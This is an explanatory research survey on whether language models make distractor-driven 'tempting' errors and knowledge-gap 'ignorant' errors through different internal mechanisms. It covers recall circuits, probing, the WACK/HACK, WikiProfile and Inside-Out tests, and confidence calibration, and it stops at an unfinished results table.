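# Do language models make tempting mistakes and ignorant mistakes through different mechanisms?

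## What is the difference between a tempting mistake and an ignorant one?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which word comes next, and those weights come to store facts about the world. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge, as distinct from information the user supplies in the prompt. Models also produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations, which can arise in more than one way.

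*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two unfinished sentences. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may continue with "Chicago". The right answer is Honolulu, but Obama and Chicago appear together in a lot of text. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model may continue with "Portland". The model has learned almost nothing about Johnston, and Portland is just a word that fits the sentence.

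A tempting mistake, such as Chicago, is a wrong answer that the model gives because of a distractor. A distractor is an attractive wrong answer, or text that pulls the model towards a wrong answer or away from the right one. It can come from the prompt or from associations learned in training. An ignorant mistake, such as Portland, is a wrong answer to a question whose answer is not stored in the model's weights.

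A mistake can be both tempting and ignorant, because "tempting" describes what drew the model to the wrong answer and "ignorant" describes what the model didn't know. For example, a model that never stored the correct answer, Honolulu, can still produce Chicago by association. The difference is clearest between a model that has stored Honolulu but answers Chicago and a model that has no stored answer and invents Portland. An observer can't tell from the answer "Chicago" alone whether the model had stored Honolulu.

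### Where the temptation comes from

Psychologists were studying this kind of error in people by 1981, when Erickson and Mattson asked participants how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people say "two", although the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts that participants gave this kind of answer 52.3% of the time across four such questions, even though they had the relevant knowledge and had been warned that some questions might be distorted. Resemblance mattered, since the illusion vanished when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon. One leading explanation is partial matching, in which people compare only some parts of a question with memory and answer once enough of them fit.

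Speckmann and Unkelbach tested two mundane explanations, that people are being polite to the questioner or not trying. Every question included a "can't say" option, but 98 students still chose the Moses-type answer for an average of 9.74 of 20 distorted questions. Paying for correct answers in later experiments reduced the illusion only slightly. The first experiment did not check what each student knew (a separate group had answered 69.7% of the underlying questions correctly), so some of those errors may have been plain ignorance. The second experiment added that check. Anyone sorting a language model's errors faces the same problem of ruling out plain ignorance.

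*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reports that early or smaller models often fell for the Moses question too, answering "two". *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested models on a set of such questions, including one about the year the astronaut Louis Armstrong walked on the Moon.

In all of these, the distractor is a false claim in the prompt. Models also often leave false assumptions in cancer patients' questions uncorrected, a finding that led to *Cancer-Myth*, a set of 585 adversarial questions verified by medical experts. A user's stated opinion ("I'm fairly sure it's Lyon") can have the same effect. Text can also distract without asserting anything false. For example, a paragraph about Lyon before a question about the capital of France can supply the model with a wrong answer. Test writers do something similar on purpose when they list plausible wrong answers beside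 the right one in a multiple-choice question.

Other distractors are already in the model's weights before it receives a prompt. Chicago is a strong association, which the model can learn just from two names often appearing together. A popular misconception, by contrast, is a complete false statement that the model has learned because many people have written it down.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built the *TruthfulQA* benchmark from such misconceptions, with 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The benchmark targets what they called imitative falsehoods, which are false answers with high likelihood on the training distribution. Training a model to imitate text rewards such answers. They contrasted these with GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). Nothing in the training objective favours that number; the model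 had just not learned multiplication well enough. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer errors of the multiplication kind and more imitative falsehoods.

Models from 2021 fit this pattern. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning barely affected scores. Odd phrasing was therefore probably not the reason larger models were less truthful on the original questions.

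The result is harder to interpret because the scoring counted "No comment" as truthful. Between the smallest and the largest GPT-3, the share of true answers fell from 37.0% to 20.4%, but the share of answers both true and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%. The smaller models therefore scored as more truthful partly because they gave more uninformative answers. However, larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version, which doesn't allow such answers, and most scores there were below chance. A model that only lacked the facts should score near chance, so a lower score suggests a bias towards the false answers.

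The scaling result has not lasted. A later version of the TruthfulQA paper reported that the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind (Gopher) and OpenAI (InstructGPT) had begun to improve slowly with size. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared TruthfulQA scores with scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, across 63 base models from 16 families. In the Pythia family, eight models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, truthfulness fell as reasoning improved (a correlation of −0.989). Above a certain size, which ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, the two rose together. The Phi and Qwen3 families, which Amin describes as trained on curated data, showed no fall at any size tested. Among 34 frontier models from ten laboratories, the correlation was +0.72. This is one author's analysis of benchmark scores, and the −0.989 correlation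 rests on eight models, but the analysis agrees with the earlier reversal. The claim that larger models are less truthful now seems to describe fairly small models trained on ordinary web text, though the notion of an imitative falsehood does not depend on that claim.

### What it means not to have a fact

Encoding is storing a fact in the weights, and recall is producing it when asked. In the simplest case of ignorance, the model never encoded the fact, because the subject is too obscure to appear in the training text or the event happened after the text was collected. Cheang and colleagues found that 94% of answers about the least popular subjects in their data, measured by Wikipedia page views, were errors of the Brenda Johnston type.

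Encoding also comes in degrees. Seeing a fact once or twice in training may move the right answer from ten-thousandth place among the candidates to fiftieth, which is still too low to be useful. Whether to call such a fact "held" is partly a matter of convention. Most researchers treat a fact as absent if no reasonable prompt elicits it.

A model that lacks a fact can still avoid a mistake by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) distinguish four states, based on whether the model has the knowledge and whether its output honestly reflects that. A model can have the fact and give it, have the fact and fail to give it, lack the fact and admit it, or lack the fact and make something up. The second and fourth states both count as hallucination.

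Two cases fit badly into any such scheme. The first is a falsehood that the model has memorised. If the weights store "smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck" much as they store "Paris is the capital of France", then a model that repeats the superstition has successfully recalled something untrue. By the definitions above, this is a tempting mistake because the model gave a popular misconception, and it is also an ignorant one if the weights do not store the truth as well. Such errors may leave few signs in the model's internal states. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tested a monitor that reads these states for signs of error, and the monitor performed near chance on confidently wrong TruthfulQA answers in all three models tried.

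A model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored when the question is worded a certain way, much as a person can fail to recall a name that is on the tip of their tongue. This mistake isn't ignorant, because the fact is in the weights, and it isn't tempting, because there was no attractive wrong answer to displace the fact. A study that sorts every error into these two classes will misclassify it.

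### The published labels

Papers use at least four pairs of terms, and each pair divides errors slightly differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took the term "semantic illusion" from the Moses question. They call an error a semantic illusion if the model gets the answer right under some rewording, instruction or decoding setting that adds no information. They call it a confabulation if the model is wrong under all of them and never expresses doubt. Cheang and colleagues instead look at how far the wrong answer depends on the subject of the sentence. The table lists these with the other labels in use.

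| Published label | When it applies | Nearest term | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing hallucination | The model is wrong but holds the right answer (Liang and colleagues have a matching state) | Tempting | Needs no distractor, so it takes in plain failures of recall |
| Unknowing hallucination | The model is wrong and does not hold the right answer | Ignorant | A strong association may still have chosen the wrong answer |
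| Associated hallucination (Cheang and colleagues) | The wrong answer depends strongly on what the model has learned about the subject | Tempting, through a learned association | Does not require the model to hold the right answer; leaves out distractors in the prompt |
| Unassociated hallucination (Cheang and colleagues) | The wrong answer depends only weakly on the subject | Ignorant | The model may hold the fact and fail to reach it |
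| Semantic illusion (Kim and colleagues) | Some equivalent way of asking gets the right answer | Tempting | Takes in unsteady recall with no distractor |
| Confabulation (Kim and colleagues) | No tested way of asking gets the right answer, and the model never expresses doubt | Ignorant | Takes in facts out of reach and stubborn misconceptions |
| Recall failure | The weights hold the fact but the model does not produce it | Tempting, if a distractor got in the way | Otherwise neither |
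| Encoding failure | The weights do not hold the fact | Ignorant | Closest match, though a distractor may still pick the wrong answer |
| Delusion | The model is wrong with high confidence | Neither | Concerns confidence only; the model may or may not hold the fact |

The Chicago error could fit all four labels or only one. It is associated if the answer depends heavily on Obama's name, and a knowing hallucination if the model's weights store Honolulu as the correct answer. It is a semantic illusion if some rewording of the question gets the model to answer Honolulu, and a delusion if the model gave Chicago a very high probability.

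Rewording made little difference to TruthfulQA scores overall, so many misconceptions like the mirror superstition would probably count as confabulations under Kim and colleagues' test. Kim and colleagues link confabulations to absent or inaccessible knowledge, but Lin and colleagues present these misconceptions as errors that a model learns too well. The confabulation label is also provisional, as Kim and colleagues point out, because trying more rewordings can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. A finding about "confabulations" does not carry over to "unassociated hallucinations" without further argument.

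### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few of their parts are enough to follow the experiments. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "Washington" may begin with the token "Wash". Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. A model is a stack of layers, and as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back:

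$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to the current one. $m^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Researchers often think of an MLP as a memory in which a pattern in the input triggers stored content.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, the raw scores for each candidate next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since every component adds to the same vector, each logit is a sum of contributions, once a rescaling step is held fixed. If $o_c$ is what component $c$ adds to the final position and $u$ is the column of the matrix belonging to a token, then, treating each city as one token,

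$$\text{logit}(\text{Chicago}) - \text{logit}(\text{Honolulu}) = \sum_c o_c \cdot (u_{\text{Chicago}} - u_{\text{Honolulu}}).$$

Chicago scores higher than Honolulu when this sum is positive. That can happen because one component raised Chicago's score, another lowered Honolulu's, or no component contributed much to Honolulu's. The output looks the same in each case, so researchers examine the model's internals to tell them apart.

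The logit lens, one of three tools that recur, applies the model's final conversion to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. This shows which token would score highest if the model stopped there. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) warn that the logit lens often yields gibberish in early layers because those states are not yet in the output format.

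A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether the answer is correct, from the model's internal states. If a probe succeeds, those states contain information about the property, but the model might not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses an internal state to produce its answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, copies an internal state from that run into a run on a different prompt, and measures how far this restores the first run's answer. The effect is near 1 if the copied state was enough to restore that answer and near 0 if it made no difference.

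### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, about 1,200 prompts each. Each prompt named a subject and a relation, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and the next token should be the attribute, "Apple". They then blocked parts of the computation and saw how this affected the answer.

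Recall begins with enrichment, in which the early layers add information about the subject at the position of its last token. By the middle and upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens most strongly associated with that position were words related to the subject. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The MLP layers add most of this information. Cancelling the early MLP layers cut the share of related words by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

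Information then moves to the last position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The relation ("is owned by") arrives first. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, the probability of the answer fell by 35 to 45%. When they stopped it from attending to the subject in somewhat later layers, the probability fell by up to 60%.

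In the final step, extraction, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick one attribute out of the enriched subject. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the eventual answer as its top token. The answer's average rank in the subject's own vector was about 1,000, far from the top. Cheang and colleagues describe the same components in a slightly different order: the subject's information moves to the last position in the middle layers, and the upper layers decode it there.

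Extraction thus selects one item from many. Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their results do not establish how extraction fails, but they suggest two possibilities. An enriched "Barack Obama" plausibly contains both Honolulu and Chicago, and the attention heads could extract the wrong one. An enriched "Brenda Johnston" would contain almost nothing to extract. A distractor in the prompt might enter by another route, since attention heads can carry a name directly from an earlier sentence to the last position.

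### What "different mechanism" could mean

The question of whether tempting and ignorant mistakes have different mechanisms can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

On the strongest reading, "different mechanisms" means that some attention heads or MLP layers produce tempting mistakes and others produce ignorant ones. Disabling the right heads would then remove the tempting mistakes and leave the ignorant ones. This is most plausible when the distractor is in the prompt, because copying a name from the prompt and retrieving one from the weights are different operations.

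A weaker reading is that the same components produce both mistakes but work on different inputs. Chicago and Portland would both come from the ordinary recall process, which received a rich vector for Obama and a nearly blank one for Brenda Johnston. Cheang and colleagues take a similar view, arguing that associated hallucinations follow the same internal path as correct answers. If they are right, the sharper internal contrast is between answers that draw on stored associations, including both correct answers and errors like Chicago, and answers that do not.

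The two kinds of mistake might also differ only in the model's confidence. Both would arise through the same mechanism from similar inputs, but a tempting wrong answer would have a larger logit lead over the alternative.

A probe that distinguishes the two kinds of mistake can't show which of these readings is right, because different components, inputs or margins would each leave differences in the internal states that it could detect. To show that the components differ, researchers have to patch or block a component and find that only one kind of mistake changes. To rule out the confidence reading, they have to compare tempting and ignorant mistakes that the model made with equal confidence. The answer may also depend on the distractor. A false claim in the prompt could work through separate attention heads even if a misleading association uses all the same components as correct recall.

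## How can researchers tell whether a model knew the answer?

Researchers have to infer whether a model had stored a fact from its answers under other conditions or from its internal states, because nobody can yet look up a fact directly in a model's weights. Four recent tests use different standards for knowing a fact, so the same error can count as ignorance under one test and as unused knowledge under another.

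### Asking six times, then changing the prompt

One approach is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) called its procedure WACK, for "Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge", and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended it. Both papers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, on short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

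The researchers show the model three solved examples and then the question, and collect six answers. They generate one with greedy decoding, which takes the top-scoring token at every step, and sample the other five at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value below 1 makes the top-scoring tokens even more likely. The researchers count a fact as known if all six answers match the reference answer and as unknown if none do. They leave out the remaining questions, which made up less than 6% of each dataset.

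By this standard, the three models knew 65–67% of the TriviaQA answers and did not know 29–32%. On Natural Questions, they knew 31–35% and did not know 60–64%.

The researchers then ask the known questions again under a different prompt, with one solved example instead of three. Some of these prompts include instructions to be accurate, some are written in the voice of a persona such as a hesitant user, and some resemble ordinary requests for help. One is a story, with spelling mistakes, about a student named Bob who only needs half marks. After these changes the models got 3–14% of the known facts wrong, sometimes with high certainty. For example, Llama first answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to give truthful and meticulously accurate responses. The instruction may not have caused the switch, because the number of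 solved examples changed too.

In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues also tried a harsher prompt that began with three questions and wrong answers to them, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. Errors on known facts rose to 11–24% with this prompt.

To check their labels, Simhi and colleagues used steering in *HACK*, which means changing a model's internal states while it runs. They averaged the states behind wrong answers ($H$) and those behind correct answers ($F$), and added a multiple of the difference to the state $E$ of each new example at 48 attention heads:

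$$E' = E + \alpha\,(F - H)$$

Steering supplies no new facts, so it should only help if the model already holds the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected roughly 13–21% of the errors on known facts and 5–7% of the errors on unknown ones. The gap held for all three models and every type of prompt, which is good evidence that the two labels correspond to different groups of errors.

It's less clear what distinguishes the groups. Steering corrected only about one in five errors on known facts, and it also corrected some errors on facts that the models supposedly lacked. Those latter corrections may be lucky guesses or mislabeled facts. There is also a selection effect, because a fact only counts as known if the model gets it right under a slightly different prompt. The model may therefore already be close to the right answer when it makes these errors, and many kinds of disturbance might correct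 them.

A result from Simhi and colleagues' 2024 paper makes this more plausible. They tried to repair errors by adding an instruction that began "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise" and told the model to do so regardless of any problems in the text. This fixed 17–34% of the errors on known facts that had appeared under their "truthful" prompts, but at most 3% of errors on unknown facts. The truthful prompts were themselves paraphrases of the instruction's opening, so the model had made these errors despite being told nearly the same thing. This suggests that for many of these facts, the instruction's wording mattered more than its meaning.

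### Separating storage from recall

If a model fails a question six times, it may never have learned the fact, or the question may not have brought it out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases by testing 13 models on WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each.

To test whether a model has encoded a fact, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the researchers give it the source text up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and ask it to continue. They also try the same passage with a direct question in place of the last sentence. Both prompts are meant to recreate the conditions in which the fact probably appeared in training.

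To test recall, they remove the passage and ask four questions. Two are direct (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two are reversed (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?), each in two wordings. The model answers every question eight times. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

Let $\mathcal{E}_f$ be the two encoding tasks for a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the four recall questions. With a threshold of one half, the definitions are:

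$$\text{the model encodes } f \iff \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f:\ g(q) > 0.5$$

$$\text{the model knows } f \iff \forall q \in Q_f:\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A fact therefore counts as encoded after one success under favourable conditions, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Calderon and colleagues chose this asymmetry deliberately, because one reproduction is enough to show that a fact is stored, but dependable knowledge shouldn't vary with the phrasing. However, the asymmetry widens the gap between encoding and knowing. A model that can always answer where Oasis first played, but not which band first played at the Boardwalk, counts as having encoded the fact but not as knowing it.

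The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking (producing intermediate text before the answer). When models trained to think did so, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps the model retrieve something it has stored. They argue that the benefit doesn't come simply from more varied attempts, because answers became more consistent with thinking. They also argue that the model isn't deducing the answer from other facts, because none of these questions needs a chain of deductions.

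In Gemini-3-Pro, obscurity reduced recall more than encoding. The model encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones. Smaller models lack many facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

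With reversed questions, too, models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when the question was reversed. But when the right answer appeared in a list of options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models.

These results suggest that six wrong answers are weak evidence of ignorance, at least in large models, but they have limits. The passage might help a model guess, although the researchers picked answers that are hard to guess from the text and turned thinking off for the encoding tasks. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the 95–98% figure may not apply to facts from other sources. Finally, a "recall failure" only means that the model did not produce a fact it had stored, and a strong competing answer may be involved in some of these failures but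 not others.

### Rewording the question

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones. This result is compatible with the Greenland example, because an average can stay the same while rewording changes some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Kim and colleagues, whose terms "semantic illusion" and "confabulation" come from a rewording test, look at individual questions.

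The researchers start with questions that the model gets wrong under the original prompt. They then ask each question again under every combination of a set of paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings. If any response is correct, they classify the error as a semantic illusion. If none is correct but at least one expresses doubt, they classify it as expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination. They classify the remaining errors as confabulations.

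The labels depend on how many paraphrases the researchers try, so they checked how many it takes for the labels to stabilize. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed with those based on all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Across decoding settings, Llama's labels agreed 85% of the time, even though it gave exactly the same text only 34% of the time.

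The next table gives the shares of errors with ten paraphrases, for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For the second row, the researchers added one instruction that let the model say "I don't know".

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Answer only, plus one that permits "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

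The share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4% even though the model's weights, and so its stored facts, stayed the same. For most of the errors that no rewording could fix, the model would express doubt if the prompt allowed it. A high rate of confabulation in a study may therefore reflect the study's instructions as much as the model's knowledge.

The share of semantic illusions barely changed and stayed above 60%, which seems to suggest that most of these models' wrong answers did not come from a lack of knowledge. But an error can count as a semantic illusion even when few paraphrases of the question lead to a correct answer. For a typical semantic illusion, only 17% of the paraphrases did so in Gemma and 13% in Llama.

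A model can also meet this criterion by guessing. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 150 responses. If a model guessed correctly 1% of the time and the guesses were independent, it would get at least one right with probability $1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 0.78$. The true probability is lower because responses to similar prompts are far from independent, and a success rate of 13–17% is too high for blind guessing on most trivia questions. Kim and colleagues also found that, on average, the paraphrases made the right answer hardly any more probable than the original question did, which suggests that they did not give the answer away. Still, the same label applies to a fact that the model nearly always gets right and one that it got right only once.

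### Looking for knowledge the model never expresses

A model could hold a fact and fail to state it under every prompt anyone tries. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by testing whether the model can rank a right answer above wrong ones, even if it never produces the right one.

Take a question $q$ with a set of correct answers $A$ and a set of plausible incorrect answers $B$, and let $S(q,a)$ be any method that uses the model to score an answer $a$. Its knowledge score is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs that it puts in the right order:

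$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

A score of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge. The score depends on the method used to rank the answers. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to generate an answer or to call the answer correct when asked. The internal method is a probe that reads the model's hidden states. If the probe ranks answers better than every external method, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

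The researchers used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If the reference answer was not among them, they added it by hand.

The main worry with a probe is that it may learn facts from its training data. To prevent this, the researchers made sure that no subject or answer appeared in both the training and test questions. For comparison, they also trained simple classifiers on the text alone, which scored about 50%, or chance, while the probe scored 64%. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, pairing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows about a topic rather than which answer is correct.

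The probe's knowledge scores were on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than those of the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, a larger model, the gap was 12.5%.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Luck is unlikely to explain this when there are many candidates, because a random ordering of one right answer and 50 wrong ones puts the right one first only 2% of the time. For these questions, a test based on sampling would find no evidence that the model knew the answer.

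However, ranking is easier than recall. A person who can't name the author of a novel may still pick the name out of a list, and people disagree about whether that person knew it. The probe is also far from perfect on single answers, as the 64% shows. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

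### One question, four tests

In *Inside-Out*, researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the reference answer is "Volvo Buses", though the researchers also accepted "Volvo". But B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

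The researchers illustrated their scores with two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model was more likely to generate "Volvo" than three of the incorrect answers, but no more likely to generate "Volvo Buses" than any of them, so the score was 3/8. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight pairs.

Only Gekhman and colleagues ran this question, but the rules of the other three tests suggest how it would fare.

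| Test | Likely course | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Six answers to one prompt | The greedy answer is "BMW", and the chance of "Volvo" in five low-temperature samples is well under 1% | Unknown |
| Passage, then questions | A passage about buses would probably bring out "Volvo"; the bare question would not | Encoded but not known, unless thinking recovers it |
| Rewording | One correct response in 150 is enough, but a paraphrase may not add the hint "bus" | Semantic illusion if any response is correct; otherwise confabulation or expressed uncertainty |
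| Probe | Both correct answers rank above all four incorrect ones | Perfect (hidden) knowledge |

The model's weights are the same in every row. The labels differ because each test requires something different: reliable answers to one prompt, completion of a familiar text, a correct answer to at least one wording of the question, or the ability to rank answers. None of these is the only correct meaning of "know", so a claim that a model "knew the answer" is hard to evaluate unless we know which test it is based on.

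### Why "knew it" does not imply "was tempted"

The six-answer test would almost certainly classify the Volvo error as an ignorant mistake, even though it looks like a clear case of a tempting one. The BMW engine is an obvious distractor, and there is evidence that the model had some grasp of the right answer.

The Greenland error has the opposite problem, because it counts as an error on a known fact even though the prompt didn't include any mention of foxes or argument against polar bears. The model may have learned a strong association between Greenland and the Arctic fox, or its knowledge of the right answer may have been so weak that a small change in wording led to the error.

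Weakly held facts can easily pass the six-answer test. Suppose that only two answers compete, each a single token, and that the right one leads by one logit. At a temperature of 1 the model would give the right answer 73% of the time. At 0.5 the lead doubles and the figure rises to 88%. The greedy answer is certain to be right, so the chance that all six are right is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/0.5}}\right)^5 \approx 0.88^5 \approx 0.53.$$

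Such a fact would count as known about half the time, although a prompt that lowered the right answer's score by slightly more than one logit relative to the wrong answer's would reverse the model's answer. By symmetry, a right answer that trails by one logit has the same 53% chance of counting as unknown. Simhi and colleagues found that other temperatures and numbers of samples gave similar labels, so there may not be many facts this close to the threshold. But even a few could account for many of the errors they study, which are just 3–14% of the known facts.

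The overlap in errors between prompts fits this picture. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared the errors that one model made on known facts under two types of prompt. Of all the errors that appeared under either type, 29–47% appeared under both. If each type had produced errors on a random 5% of known facts, the overlap would be about 3%, so some facts are clearly more fragile than others, though more than half of the errors appeared under only one type. But a fact might be fragile because it has a strong rival or because the model stored it poorly, and the overlap is compatible with both.

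To explain an error as tempting, researchers need evidence, beyond the error itself, that something drew the model toward the wrong answer. For example, the wrong answer might appear in the prompt, or occur often with the subject in training text, and the model should return to the right answer when researchers remove that influence. The model's choice of the Arctic fox isn't enough to show that the answer was tempting. If it were, every error on a known fact would be tempting by definition, and the term would no longer separate a model misled by a false claim from one that knows the fact poorly.

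The prompt with three wrong answers comes closer to such evidence, because the model made more errors when the researchers planted falsehoods. But those falsehoods were about other questions. "Helium" is not a plausible alternative to "polar bear", so the model was probably continuing a pattern of wrong answers rather than being drawn to a particular one.

Studies that compare errors on known and unknown facts test whether the model had the answer, and only indirectly test whether a tempting alternative caused the error. To isolate the effect of temptation, researchers would need to hold knowledge fixed. For example, they could take facts that a model has encoded equally well and add a distractor to only half of the prompts.

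## Are tempting mistakes made with more confidence?

The evidence gives limited support to the idea that models make tempting mistakes more confidently than ignorant ones, and the results depend heavily on how researchers measure confidence. One might expect this difference because a strong association favours the wrong answer in a tempting mistake, while no answer stands out in an ignorant one. If the difference were reliable, researchers could use confidence to tell the two apart easily, without examining the model's internals.

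### Three measures of confidence, and calibration

Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Some researchers use only the first token, and others average over all of them. Verbal confidence is the model's rating of its own answer. A researcher can ask for a percentage, or ask whether the answer is true and read off the probability of the token "True", which is called P(True). Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the samples by meaning and measuring how widely the model spreads its probability over the groups, so low entropy means high confidence.

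These measures can disagree about a single answer. If a model splits its probability between "New York" and "NYC", each gets a modest token probability, although every sample means the same thing. A model might also produce five different birth years for an obscure person in five samples, yet report 90% confidence in whichever one the researcher shows it.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

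$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all with 90% confidence. It gets 76 of 80 plain questions right and 4 of 20 misleading ones. All the answers fall into one bin with an accuracy of 80%, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points (an ECE of 0.10). On the misleading questions alone, accuracy is 20% and the gap is 70 points. The overall gap hides some of this overconfidence because the model is slightly underconfident on the plain questions, where its accuracy is 95%.

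A model can therefore have a low overall ECE and still be severely overconfident on the questions that contain a distractor. ECE can also fall without any change in confidence if accuracy rises to match it. If the model in the example had reported 80% confidence every time, its overall ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped identify the wrong answers. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

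### What happens when researchers add wrong options

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested six models, all now old, on the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. Each model answered every question twice, once unaided and once by choosing from the right answer and three plausible wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had written.

GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037 when it was given the answer options. Most of the improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 35% to 73%, rather than from the distractors making the model more cautious. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so GPT-4o's average confidence was at most about 80% without the options and at least about 70% with them. Its average confidence therefore fell by roughly 10 points at most, while accuracy rose by 38.

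The list always included the right answer, so it helped the models as well as tempting them. The help had a much larger effect, but every model also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the list. Chhikara concludes that larger models are more easily distracted. The table gives the study's results, plus a last column showing the share of each model's originally correct answers that became wrong.

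| Model | Right unaided | Right with options | ECE unaided | ECE with options | Lost answers, as a share of answers that changed | Lost answers, as a share of those right unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
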